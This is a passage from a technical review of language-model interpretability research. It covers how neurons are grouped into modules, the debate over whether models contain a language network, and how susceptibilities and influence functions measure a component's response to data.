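- activation modularity, the average response over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module;
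- balance, K / Σₖ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|), the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts.

Without the second quantity, the best score could come from one huge module and several tiny ones. The harmonic mean drops sharply if even one module is tiny.

There are too many possible partitions to try them all, so an algorithm called IterD improves an initial one, which can come from a standard clustering method. With the texts held fixed, it moves each neuron in turn to the module that raises the objective most. Then it does the same for each text with the neurons held fixed, and it alternates between the two steps until nothing moves. Because the search is greedy, it can stop at a partition that is good but not the best.

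Yu and colleagues tested IterD on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. As expected, it beat five clustering methods on its own objective in every setting, since the others are not designed to maximise it. In a fairer comparison, they reduced each text to K numbers, the average activity of each module, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the text was about coding, maths, translation or one of four other categories. With ten modules in the largest model, a logistic regression was right 75.4% of the time using IterD's modules, against 73.4% for the best rival method. The lead was larger with five modules, at 60.0% to 52.5%, and with 20 it was 81.8% to 79.9%.

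The modules also seem to form a hierarchy. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module for algorithmic programming at K = 10 splits at K = 20 into more specialised modules, including one for code analysis and debugging. A language model supplied these labels by summarising the texts that activated each module most.

These results show that the modules carry information about a text's topic, but not that the model uses them to write code or do arithmetic, because the main experiments include no ablation. Averaging over a whole text also hides the order of activations within it. In a table of these averages, a group of neurons that responds to digits could look the same as a group that carries out addition.

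### What drives a neuron and what it affects

A neuron's activation shows what it responds to, while a circuit is a claim about what its components do. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested whether grouping units by what they respond to gives the same groups as grouping them by what they do. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, discarded 21 that performed badly, and grouped the 64 units in each hidden layer by several measures of similarity.

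Two of the measures are upstream, meaning that they compare what drives the units. One is the covariance of two units' activations across images, ignoring sign. The other asks whether the same small changes to the image affect both units. Two more are downstream, comparing what the units affect. One asks whether the units push the network's outputs in similar directions. The other is based on the loss L and the activations hᵢ and hⱼ of two units:

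|average over images of ∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|.

This measure is large if changing one unit in a pair alters how much the loss depends on the other. The researchers used each measure with and without normalisation, giving eight in all. For each one, they chose the groups that maximised how far the similarity within groups exceeded the level expected by chance.

Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belong together, and so did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. This surprised the researchers, who had expected all eight measures to give similar results. The disagreement already existed in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. It could arise because, for example, two units may both respond to the loop in a 9, while one raises the score for 9 and the other lowers the score for 4. Conversely, a loop detector and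 a line detector may both raise the score for 9.

Lange and colleagues found that dropout gave their networks much higher modularity scores, because it turned units into near-copies of each other. A high score can therefore reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour. The finding also makes it more plausible that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, as Kevin Wang and colleagues guessed, though it comes from a very different kind of network.

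In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) studied networks of 100 units whose activity feeds back into the network over time. One task was to decide which of two noisy signals had the higher average. The researchers grouped units by the correlation of their activity and found four modules. One was more active when the first signal was ahead, and another when the second was.

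Cutting the first module's connections to the output reduced accuracy almost to zero on trials where the first signal was the right answer, while accuracy stayed high on the others. Cutting the second module's connections reversed this pattern. Each module serves as a control for the other, so general damage to the network can't explain the result.

Tanner and colleagues also removed units one at a time and measured how each removal changed the way the network's state evolves. Units with correlated activity tended to have similar effects when removed. The correlation between similarity of activity and similarity of effect was 0.59 in a simple go/no-go task and 0.26 in the two-signal task. Squaring these figures shows that similarity of activity accounted for about 35% of the variation in similarity of effect in the first task and about 7% in the second.

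So what activates a unit is often only a weak guide to its effects. The study doesn't overturn the 2022 result, because it measured effects on the network's internal state rather than its output or loss, and because feedback connections make upstream and downstream hard to separate. Neither the ICA studies nor Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison in a language model, so we can't assume that groups based on activation in such a model match groups based on effect. Susceptibilities have an initial advantage here, because their calculation involves the model's loss.

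### Whether correlated activity can explain anything

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over a similar problem with models of functional connectivity, or coordinated activity, in the brain. Kostić and Khalifa, in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*, call the sceptical position the Wrong Stuff Objection and trace it to the philosophers Carl Craver and James Woodward. According to the objection, an explanation should show how working parts produce an effect. But the parts in these models are cubes on a grid, or the places where someone attached electrodes, and the links between them are only correlations. On this view, the models may describe the brain, but they do not explain how it works.

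Kostić and Khalifa reject the objection. They accept, for the sake of argument, that explanations must be causal or mechanistic and that a correlation cannot itself be the explanatory link. But they argue that a correlation can still explain something else, as when the coincidence of high winds and dry conditions explains a wildfire. One of their examples is a study of epilepsy patients starting or stopping medication, in which average brain-wide synchrony fell in those who responded well and rose in those who responded badly. They treat the drug as an intervention on synchrony, which makes synchrony a cause of seizures and not merely a sign of them.

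Their argument about groups of brain regions depends on two conditions. Good performance on a task must be evidence of the mental function being studied, and the correlated units must correspond to real anatomical parts. They don't assume that regions with correlated activity influence each other, only that the regions contribute jointly to the function. If the regions do contribute jointly, the function should suffer when one region is less active, and also when two regions are less coordinated.

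Half of the objection is weaker for language models, because a hidden unit is a real part of the network rather than a cube on an arbitrary grid. Ablation does not fully answer the other half. In GPT-2, performance drops when certain neurons are switched off, which supports the first prediction. This result does not test the second prediction, because switching neurons off removes both their activity and their coordination. The drop might have been just as large if each neuron had been important on its own.

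The results for the larger models also answer the objection poorly, because they don't link the neurons to a particular function. Qwen failed all seven tasks the researchers tried when they switched off its networks, but general damage to the model could have caused the same failures. Tanner and colleagues answer the objection best, because each of their modules affected one decision and not the other, but they studied networks of 100 units trained on simple tasks. In language models, ablation has shown that ICA can find important neurons, but not yet that the groups are mechanisms.

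### Whether neurons are the right units

All of these methods also treat the neuron as a sensible unit to group. Interpretability researchers have generally held that neurons often mix unrelated concepts, which is one reason they train separate features for attribution graphs. If a neuron responds to both legal text and chess notation, its correlations with other neurons blend two patterns, but ULCMOD must assign it to a single module.

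Two findings make neurons look more promising. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable, and estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job. Anthropic researchers separately reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

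Neither finding directly supports the earlier studies. Cammarata's estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron with one job when positive and another when negative still counts as clean. ULCMOD ignores the sign, so it would merge the two jobs. Ordinary correlation keeps the sign but treats the jobs as opposite ends of one scale. Anthropic's result allows for a neuron to contribute to different concepts in different texts, in which case its module might change with the text. Tanner and colleagues saw something similar in a network trained on two tasks. They could tell which task it was doing from how its units grouped.

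The findings also matter less for the studies that did not use hidden units. The February 2025 study grouped the outputs of MLP blocks, and the fingerprint study grouped the outputs of whole transformer layers. Each hidden unit passes through its own nonlinear function, which pushes it toward being meaningful by itself during training. The individual numbers in the block and layer outputs do not pass through such a function. A fairer test of co-activation would start from hidden units and give each one two columns in the response matrix, one for positive activations and one for negative.

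## Whether language models contain a language network

Researchers have used both approaches to ask whether a language model has a distinct set of parts for language, as the human brain appears to. Their answers look contradictory, mainly because the studies use different definitions of a language network.

### The network in the brain

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a localizer, an experiment that compares brain activity under two closely matched conditions. Volunteers in an fMRI scanner read sentences and lists of made-up words. The regions that respond more to the sentences are mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. They respond weakly to arithmetic, music and computer code. People with damage confined to these regions lose much of their language but can still largely do arithmetic, reason, and work out what other people are thinking. Grammar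 and word meaning activate the same regions. Some neuroscientists dispute the network's boundaries, and others reject the separation of language from thought because it rests on fMRI, which tracks rapid changes poorly.

Kyle Mahowald and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). They distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of grammar, word formation and word meaning, from functional competence, the ability to use language to get things done, which also requires reasoning and knowledge of the world. If models are organised like the brain, formal tasks should share parts that functional tasks don't need.

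### Units that respond to sentences

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the neuroscientists' localizer to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every transformer block. Each number in that output counts as a unit, so Llama-3 8B, with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per block, has 131,072 units. They scored each unit with Welch's t-statistic,

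t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average sizes of the unit's activation on sentences and on non-words, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. The highest-scoring units, between 0.125% and 1% of the total, made up the model's "language network".

The researchers then ablated these units in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters. Removing 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the 1% was chosen at random.

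The units' responses to new texts also resembled those of the brain's language regions. On average, the units responded most to sentences, less to scrambled sentences and to grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled non-words. They responded less to equations and C++ code than to ordinary language.

Units chosen this way form a weaker kind of structure than a module. The localizer reduces each unit's behaviour to a single score, so two units can both prefer sentences but otherwise have nothing in common. One might track verbs and the other punctuation, and their activations might be unrelated across many kinds of text. The researcher also fixes the size of the set, and every model has a top 1%, so only the ablations and the tests on new texts can show that the set is more than a product of the selection method.

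The ablations show that the models need these units for language, but not that the units serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task posed in words. Damage to the brain's language regions impairs language much more selectively.

### Follow-ups and criticism

Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle, who ran the main circuit study on this question, offer a less interesting explanation for the damage. In every model, a few units have outputs up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding their values can ruin performance. The localizer may have selected these units, and setting them to zero would hurt the model whatever their function.

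The objection is weaker here because the t-statistic doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 leaves its score unchanged. But a unit with a large output could still score highly if its activations differed reliably between sentences and non-words. As in the ICA studies, there is no control set of units with equally large outputs from outside the selection.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried a different control on two other localizers, one for theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe) and one for mathematics. The original study had found specialised units for theory of mind in only four of ten models, and for mathematics in only three. Jamaa and colleagues tested 16 models, comparing the effect of removing each localizer's top 1% of units with that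 of removing random units or the least active ones. Removing the top units did no more damage than removing the control units, and on one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did significantly more. Removing the mathematics localizer's units also harmed theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. They did not retest the language localizer, so its result stands, but a comparison with random units alone now looks like weak evidence for it.

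*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) is the best follow-up on grammar. The researchers compared grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, and selected the top 1% of units for each phenomenon. The sets selected from two halves of the data shared 63–95% of their units. This overlap fell to 1%, the level expected by chance, when the researchers randomly assigned the grammatical and ungrammatical labels to grammatical sentences, so the method doesn't pick the same units regardless of the contrast. Ablating a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy on it by an average of 7.6 percentage points, against 1.7 for random units, though the average drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. Ablating the selected units still did more damage than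 ablating random ones when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zero.

This study used 67 contrasts instead of one, which brings it much closer to a search for modules. It found no general grammar module. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The clearest grouping was agreement, in which one word's form must match another's, as in "the keys are". The top-1% sets for different types of agreement shared 15–23% of their units, compared with 6–8% between agreement and other phenomena. Sets for different phenomena involving quantifiers, such as "every" or "fewer than", shared only 2%.

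The scoring method can also affect which language-specific neurons are found. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for neurons specific to English or Chinese in 17 models. One method reliably located only the Chinese neurons, while another did so only for the English neurons.

### Circuits for grammar

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks:

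- matching a verb to its subject;
- matching a pronoun to a person's gender;
- choosing between "ever" and "never";
- naming a category ("Roses are a type of…");
- forming the singular or plural of an invented word.

The five functional tasks were indirect object identification, tracking objects in boxes, recalling an object's colour, completing a range of years, and matching countries with capitals. The last task ran in both directions, for a total of 11 circuits per model.

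They found the circuits with a refined form of attribution patching, which takes the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. They ranked connections by the absolute size of their estimated effect and kept the fewest needed to reach 85% faithfulness. Average circuit size ranged from 0.4% to 4.75% of the model's connections, depending on the task.

For each pair of tasks, the researchers calculated overlap, the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number in either. They also calculated cross-task faithfulness, how much of the model's performance on one task the other task's circuit recovers.

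| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlap between circuits shows hardly any sign of a language network. Grammar circuits share only slightly more with one another than with circuits for other tasks. When the researchers clustered tasks by overlap, the year task joined a group of grammar tasks, and category naming joined the functional tasks. The overlap is still well above chance, since most comparisons with realistic random circuits gave less than 0.02. Part of the overlap comes from MLP blocks, all of which appeared in every circuit. Removing the connections common to all tasks shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

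Functional tasks also require the model to read English, which could make their circuits overlap more with grammar circuits. To check, Hanna and colleagues rewrote the functional tasks with little or no ordinary language, turning the year task into "1842 < 18", for example. They tried this in Llama-3 8B, and the overlap with grammar circuits remained low but above zero.

Cross-task faithfulness gives more support for a language network. A typical grammar circuit recovers only 11% of performance on another grammar task, but it recovers even less on functional tasks. Clustering the tasks by this measure grouped all five formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones. The split was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from individual numbers in the components' outputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that testing whole components can inflate accuracy,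 but this inflation would also raise grammar circuits' scores on functional tasks, so it doesn't obviously explain the split.

### How circuits can transfer with little overlap

The difference between overlap and cross-task faithfulness is clearest for closely related tasks. In Llama-3 8B, circuits for completing a range of years, a range of prices and an increasing sequence had overlaps of only 0.25 to 0.31, although earlier work on GPT-2 small had found that circuits for such variants transfer well. Most circuits for the functional tasks had a cross-task faithfulness near 1 on the rewritten versions, yet no pair had an overlap much above 0.5. Because even closely related tasks have such low overlaps, an overlap of 0.15 is less negligible than it seems.

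The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. The pronoun circuit contains 0.4% of connections on average and the category circuit 4.75%, so their overlap would be only about 0.08 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

Overlap also weights every connection equally. Suppose two circuits of 100 connections share only the ten that account for most of each circuit's performance. Their overlap is 10/190, or about 0.05, but each might perform the other's task well. Redundancy can also make overlap low, because circuits can contain different connections that perform the same function, as in phantom specialization.

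If a circuit found for one task scores well on another, that doesn't prove the two tasks use the same mechanism, because the score can come partly from leaving out components that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues conclude that models have a loose pool of mechanisms for grammar, and that different combinations of them can solve the same task. They contrast this with the brain's language network, which is thought to support all formal tasks without internal divisions.

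### A larger test

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report a much sharper separation. They ran six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They associate each domain with a different brain network. For each task they used pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and scored every hidden MLP neuron by attribution patching. A neuron scored highly only if its activation differed between the two prompts and the difference affected the answer. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap largely recovered the four domains.

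Researchers tested for causal effects by taking the neurons found on one task and, during another task, replacing their activations with those from the alternative prompt. Replacing the activations of neurons from a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Setting the activations to zero gave similar results. This is the strongest evidence so far that some neurons matter for language but hardly at all for reasoning.

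However, the language domain was narrow. Five of its eight tasks test agreement, and a sixth tests singular and plural forms of invented words. Agreement is the one area of grammar where Kryvosheieva and colleagues found substantial sharing, so the shared neurons may belong to an agreement module rather than a language network. GPT-2 also showed the division between language and everything else, even though it can't do the reasoning tasks, so the division doesn't depend on a model being able to reason.

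### What the disagreement is about

The two ablation results conflict most clearly. Removing AlKhamissi's units leaves a model unable to do any task posed in words, while removing Han's language neurons barely affects reasoning. These results can both be true because the two methods use different contrasts, which select different units. A unit that helps the model process English is more active on sentences than on non-words, so AlKhamissi's localizer selects it. But the unit may respond almost identically to "the key is" and "the keys are", and Han's method would then score it close to zero. Hanna's circuits also come from pairs of similar prompts, so they too omit much of what the model needs to process either prompt.

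Whether language models contain a language network therefore depends on how the term is defined. There is fairly good evidence that models have units they need to use language at all, although the outlier objection remains open. There is also evidence for neurons that affect agreement and little else. The response-based study of 67 phenomena and the circuit study both provide evidence against a single set of parts that every grammatical task relies on. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that ablation can isolate components for different language functions, but that the resulting impairments are highly entangled.

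There may also be a real disagreement about how many components grammar tasks share. Han and colleagues find a clear language group by overlap, while Hanna and colleagues do not. But Han's team studied the few most important hidden neurons in large models trained to follow instructions, and Hanna's studied nearly complete circuits in small models without that training. Running both methods on one model with the same tasks would show which difference matters. Another useful test would be whether units chosen by the sentence localizer appear in grammar circuits more often than equally large units do. Neither AlKhamissi's team nor Hanna's tested this.

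## How a component's response to data is measured with susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues measure a component's response using the model's loss rather than activations. They estimate how much small changes to one component's weights raise the loss, and how that amount would change if the data contained slightly more of some kind of text. This gives one number, a susceptibility, for each pairing of a component with a kind of text.

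The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field. Here the network corresponds to the material, and the change in the data to the field.

### Weight settings near the trained model

A trained model has one set of weights, w\*. To define a response, Baker and colleagues consider many other weight settings w close to w\* and give each one a probability proportional to

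exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

This distribution is the local posterior. In Bayesian statistics, a posterior gives the probabilities of hypotheses after seeing the data, and here each hypothesis is a weight setting. L(w) is the average loss on the training distribution with weights w, and ‖w − w\*‖ is the distance between w and the trained weights w\*. The researcher chooses nβ, which controls how much a higher loss lowers a setting's probability, and γ, which controls how much a greater distance lowers it.

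Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. Ignoring the distance penalty, a weight setting that raises the loss by 0.1 is e⁻³, or about 5%, as likely as w\*. A weight that has no effect on the loss still can't move far, because the distance penalty limits its standard deviation to 1/√300, or about 0.06.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gives two reasons for studying a cloud of weight settings and not just the trained model. The first is a working assumption that the way a model computes its output affects how the loss changes around w\*, which the loss at w\* alone can't show. The second is the mathematical fact that an average over the cloud can be differentiated with respect to the data distribution.

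The response concerns one component C, such as an attention head. Let v be the weights inside C and u all the others, with trained values v\* and u\*. The quantity to track, which physicists would call the observable, is

φ_C = L(u\*, v) − L(u\*, v\*).

This is the rise in average loss when C's weights change to v and all other weights keep their trained values. Later components still receive C's altered output, so φ_C includes effects that reach the prediction through them.

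### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Let q be the training distribution and q′ another distribution, such as computer code. Mixing them gives

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′,

so h = 0.1 means 90% ordinary training text and 10% code. The average loss on the mixture is L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on code minus the loss on ordinary training text, both with weights w.

As h increases, weight settings that do well on code become more likely, and the average of φ_C over the cloud may change. Writing that average as ⟨φ_C⟩_h, the susceptibility is its initial rate of change, divided by nβ:

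χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩_h/dh at h = 0.

Measuring this directly would require a new cloud for every shift in the data. A standard result from statistical physics avoids that. The derivation has four steps:

1. Adding hΔL to the loss multiplies the probability of each weight setting by e^(−nβhΔL), which is approximately 1 − nβhΔL when h is small.
2. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so divide them by their new total, approximately 1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩. Averages without a subscript use the original cloud.
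3. The new average of φ_C is therefore (⟨φ_C⟩ − nβh⟨φ_CΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩). To first order in h, this equals ⟨φ_C⟩ − nβh(⟨φ_CΔL⟩ − ⟨φ_C⟩⟨ΔL⟩).
4. The expression in the last brackets is the covariance of φ_C and ΔL. Differentiating with respect to h and dividing by nβ gives

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ΔL].

Intuitively, the shift takes probability away from weight settings that are unusually bad at code. The average of φ_C falls if φ_C tends to be high in those settings, and stays the same if φ_C is unrelated to performance on code.

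Everything on the right-hand side comes from the original cloud. A researcher can therefore sample weight settings near w\* once, record their losses on many kinds of text, and calculate the response to each corresponding shift without retraining the model.

The result describes the cloud around a finished model, and a model trained from scratch on different data could end up far from it. Still, two studies suggest that such covariances can predict the effects of retraining. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used them to predict how changes to the training set would affect the loss on particular examples, and matched the best existing methods.

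In the other study, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on grids in which the occupied cells always form a connected path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities implied that the model would learn this rule more easily from sparser grids, and models retrained on data weighted towards sparse grids did learn it faster. Both studies tracked the loss of the whole model, not φ_C, so they support the general approach but don't show that susceptibilities predict how a particular component would change.

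### Responses to single tokens

The shift can be as narrow as a single prediction, the token y after the context x. If ℓ_xy is the loss on that prediction, ΔL becomes ℓ_xy − L, and

χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

Averaging these per-token susceptibilities over text drawn from q′ gives the susceptibility for q′ as a whole. Baker and colleagues checked this in their 3-million-parameter model by estimating the two quantities separately. The estimates had a correlation of 0.958, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 9.8, close to the 10 expected from the 10% shift they had used for the whole datasets.

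Per-token values also show when positive and negative responses cancel out in the total. For one head, the positive values on a sample of web pages summed to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000, so the overall response was close to zero. Web pages already make up a large part of the training data, so it makes sense that adding more would change little.

A component's susceptibility for the same token can also change sign with context. In scientific papers, one head usually had a positive susceptibility for "to" as an ordinary English word and a negative one for "to" inside a LaTeX command. Another head's susceptibility for a slash was typically positive in web addresses and negative between alternatives, as in "either/or".

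Here is a small calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a researcher draws four settings of one head's weights and records φ_C and the token's excess loss, ℓ_xy − L:

| Draw | φ_C | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The products of the two columns are 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, which average 0.05. The covariance is 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0125, so χ_xy = −0.0125.

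### Expression and suppression

Before interpreting the sign, researchers standardise each component's values by subtracting their mean over all sampled tokens and dividing by their standard deviation. If this head's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.005, then −0.0125 becomes −2.5. If the mean were −0.02, the same raw value would become +1.5.

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative standardised value as expression, in which weight changes in the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely. We would expect this if the component helps to predict the token. They interpret a positive value as suppression, in which weight changes that raise the overall loss tend to make the token more likely. When the mean is 0, the head in the example expresses its token.

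But the sign is relative to the average token, so a positive value can mean either that a component suppresses a continuation or only that it helps it less than average. In the example, the average loss rises by 0.1 from one draw to the next, while the token's own loss rises by 0.2. If another token's loss rises by only 0.05 per draw, its excess loss falls by 0.05 each time. Its χ_xy is then +0.00625, and the head appears to suppress it, even though damaging the head also makes this token less likely. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by checking the sign of Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy], which uses the token's own loss without subtracting the average.

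Standardising also removes the effect of a hard-to-compute factor that the usual estimate leaves out. The factor differs between components but is the same for every token, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it exactly, as Elliott and Murfet (2026) show in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*. But a head that hardly responds to anything then counts as much as one that responds strongly, even though the weaker head's values may be mostly noise.

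Raw sizes are also hard to compare between datasets. A dataset very unlike the training text changes the mixture more for the same h, so it can produce a larger susceptibility without being more relevant to the component.

### Sampling the nearby weights

The local posterior covers far too many weight settings to list, so researchers sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). For each component, they start at v\* and repeatedly apply the update

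v ← v − (ε/2)[nβ∇L(u\*, v) + γ(v − v\*)] + noise.

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's weights, estimated from a small batch of text. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, and the next term pulls them back towards their trained values. The random noise, with variance ε for each weight, keeps them from settling at a minimum. As the weights move, the researchers record φ_C and the loss on every token they want to study.

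Baker and colleagues set ε to 0.001 and averaged over four separate runs, or chains. They took 200 draws per chain for whole datasets and 100 for single tokens. Their estimate is

χ̂_xy = −⟨φ_C(ℓ_xy − L)⟩_C + ⟨φ_C⟩_C ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_all.

The averages marked C come from draws in which only the weights of component C vary. The average marked "all" comes from a separate chain in which every weight varies, because a shift in the data changes the probabilities of all the model's weights.

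This can change the sign of the estimate. In the example above, both averages of the excess loss were implicitly 0.15. If the token's excess loss instead averages 0.25 in the all-weights chain, the estimate becomes −0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = +0.0125.

The all-weights average also adds the same list of token values to every head's column of the response matrix, multiplied by that head's average φ_C. This shared pattern might explain part of the pattern that George Wang and colleagues found across all 16 heads. If so, we could infer little from that part about what the heads have in common.

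The estimate uses a finite sample of text instead of the full training distribution, and the theory assumes that w\* is a minimum of the loss, which training reaches only approximately. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that the estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows. The proof requires nβ to grow without limit, but Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30.

Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality to be the method's main limitation. Consecutive draws resemble each other, so 200 draws contain less information than 200 independent ones. Kreer and colleagues add that sampling accurately around a neural network is notoriously difficult. They also note that nobody has a rigorous way to choose β and γ, which are part of the definition of the local posterior. A chain may also stray so far from w\* that we can no longer learn much about the trained model from its draws.

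### A small response matrix

With enough data patterns and components, researchers can build a response matrix. Here is an invented one for four heads:

| Data pattern | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Word endings | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Closing brackets | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Digits | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each column has a mean of 0, so the total variation is the sum of the squared entries, which is 24. The top two rows are multiples of (−2, −2, 1, 1) and contribute 20 of this. This direction is the first principal component, which separates A and B from C and D and accounts for 20/24, or 83%, of the variance. The other two rows are multiples of (0, 0, 1, −1), which separates C from D and accounts for the remaining 4/24. Scaling the columns to equal variance, as in full standardisation, would change the shares to 75% and 25% but leave the groups the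 same.

A and B respond identically, so they are an obvious candidate for a module. But the matrix, like a table of gene correlations, can't show whether A feeds into B. To find out, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by path patching from A to B. It's also unclear from the matrix how to group C and D, because they respond alike to repeated phrases and word endings but in opposite ways to closing brackets and digits.

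Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to show that such a matrix can reflect real structure. The magnet is a 20-by-20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. They divided the grid into three regions, with a wall between two of them and the third open to both. They calculated the covariance between each of six chosen spins and the total magnetisation of each region. Every spin had its highest covariance, between about 25 and 41, with its own region. Spins beside the wall had covariances of 11 to 16 with the third region but only 0 to 1 with the region on the other side of the wall. The covariances therefore recovered the layout without direct information about the wall.

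The temperature affects how clearly the structure appears. In a related simulation, a wall with a small gap split the grid into two halves. At intermediate temperatures, a spin's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the critical temperature, where correlations extend across the whole grid, the ratio fell towards 1. In a neural network, nβ plays the role of inverse temperature, so a poor choice of nβ could hide a real division between components.

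The magnet is a convenient case because nearby spins influence each other directly and the walls are simple. Elliott and Murfet also describe a theoretical result on noisy Turing machines, idealised computers that make random errors. If a program consists of a controller and two subroutines that handle different symbols, this division limits how complex certain blocks of the response matrix can be. A noisy Turing machine is a better analogy for a network's computations than a magnet is, but it is still very different from a language model.

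For language models, Baker and colleagues suggest that each row of the matrix mixes the effects of simpler patterns in the data, which they call modes. *Patterning* uses the matrix in reverse to choose training data that would produce a desired change in the model.

### Influence functions

Susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions, an older statistical tool for estimating how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. If φ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question, the classical formula for the influence of example i is

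−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and all three terms are evaluated at w\*. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion rows, and it usually has no inverse because the loss is flat in some directions. Kreer and colleagues replace the formula with the covariance −Cov[ℓᵢ, φ] over the local posterior, which doesn't require inverting H. When H does have an inverse, they show that the classical formula is the leading term of the covariance.

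In Pythia-2.8B, the method finds sensible relations between individual tokens. For example, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" rise and fall together, as do the losses on "3" and "three".

Influence functions and susceptibilities are both computed from a covariance in which the loss on a piece of text represents the change in the data. Kreer and colleagues' influence functions pair that loss with the loss on another piece of text, so their table relates texts to texts, while Baker and colleagues' susceptibilities pair it with φ_C, so their table relates texts to components.

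The classical formula can't replace this, because it always gives zero for φ_C. The trained weights are at least approximately at a minimum of the loss, so the gradient of φ_C is zero there. The susceptibility of φ_C depends on the curvature and more complicated features of the loss.

A component with one weight w, whose trained value is 0, shows the role of curvature. Suppose that the average loss is ½aw² and the loss on one token is ½bw², with a and b both positive. Ignoring the distance penalty, the susceptibility is

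χ = −(b − a) / (2a(nβ)²).

The susceptibility is negative when the token's loss rises more steeply than the average, and positive when it rises less steeply. Different tokens therefore have different susceptibilities even though the loss in this example is a simple bowl. So Elliott and Murfet seem to go too far when they argue that the patterns Baker and colleagues found are direct evidence that the loss has cubic terms and isn't a simple bowl.

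### The local learning coefficient

The choice of φ_C comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. It covers models, including neural networks, whose loss is flat in some directions, so that standard results about fitting a model do not apply. Its central measure of complexity near a trained model is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which researchers estimate as

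λ = nβ(⟨L⟩ − L(w\*)).

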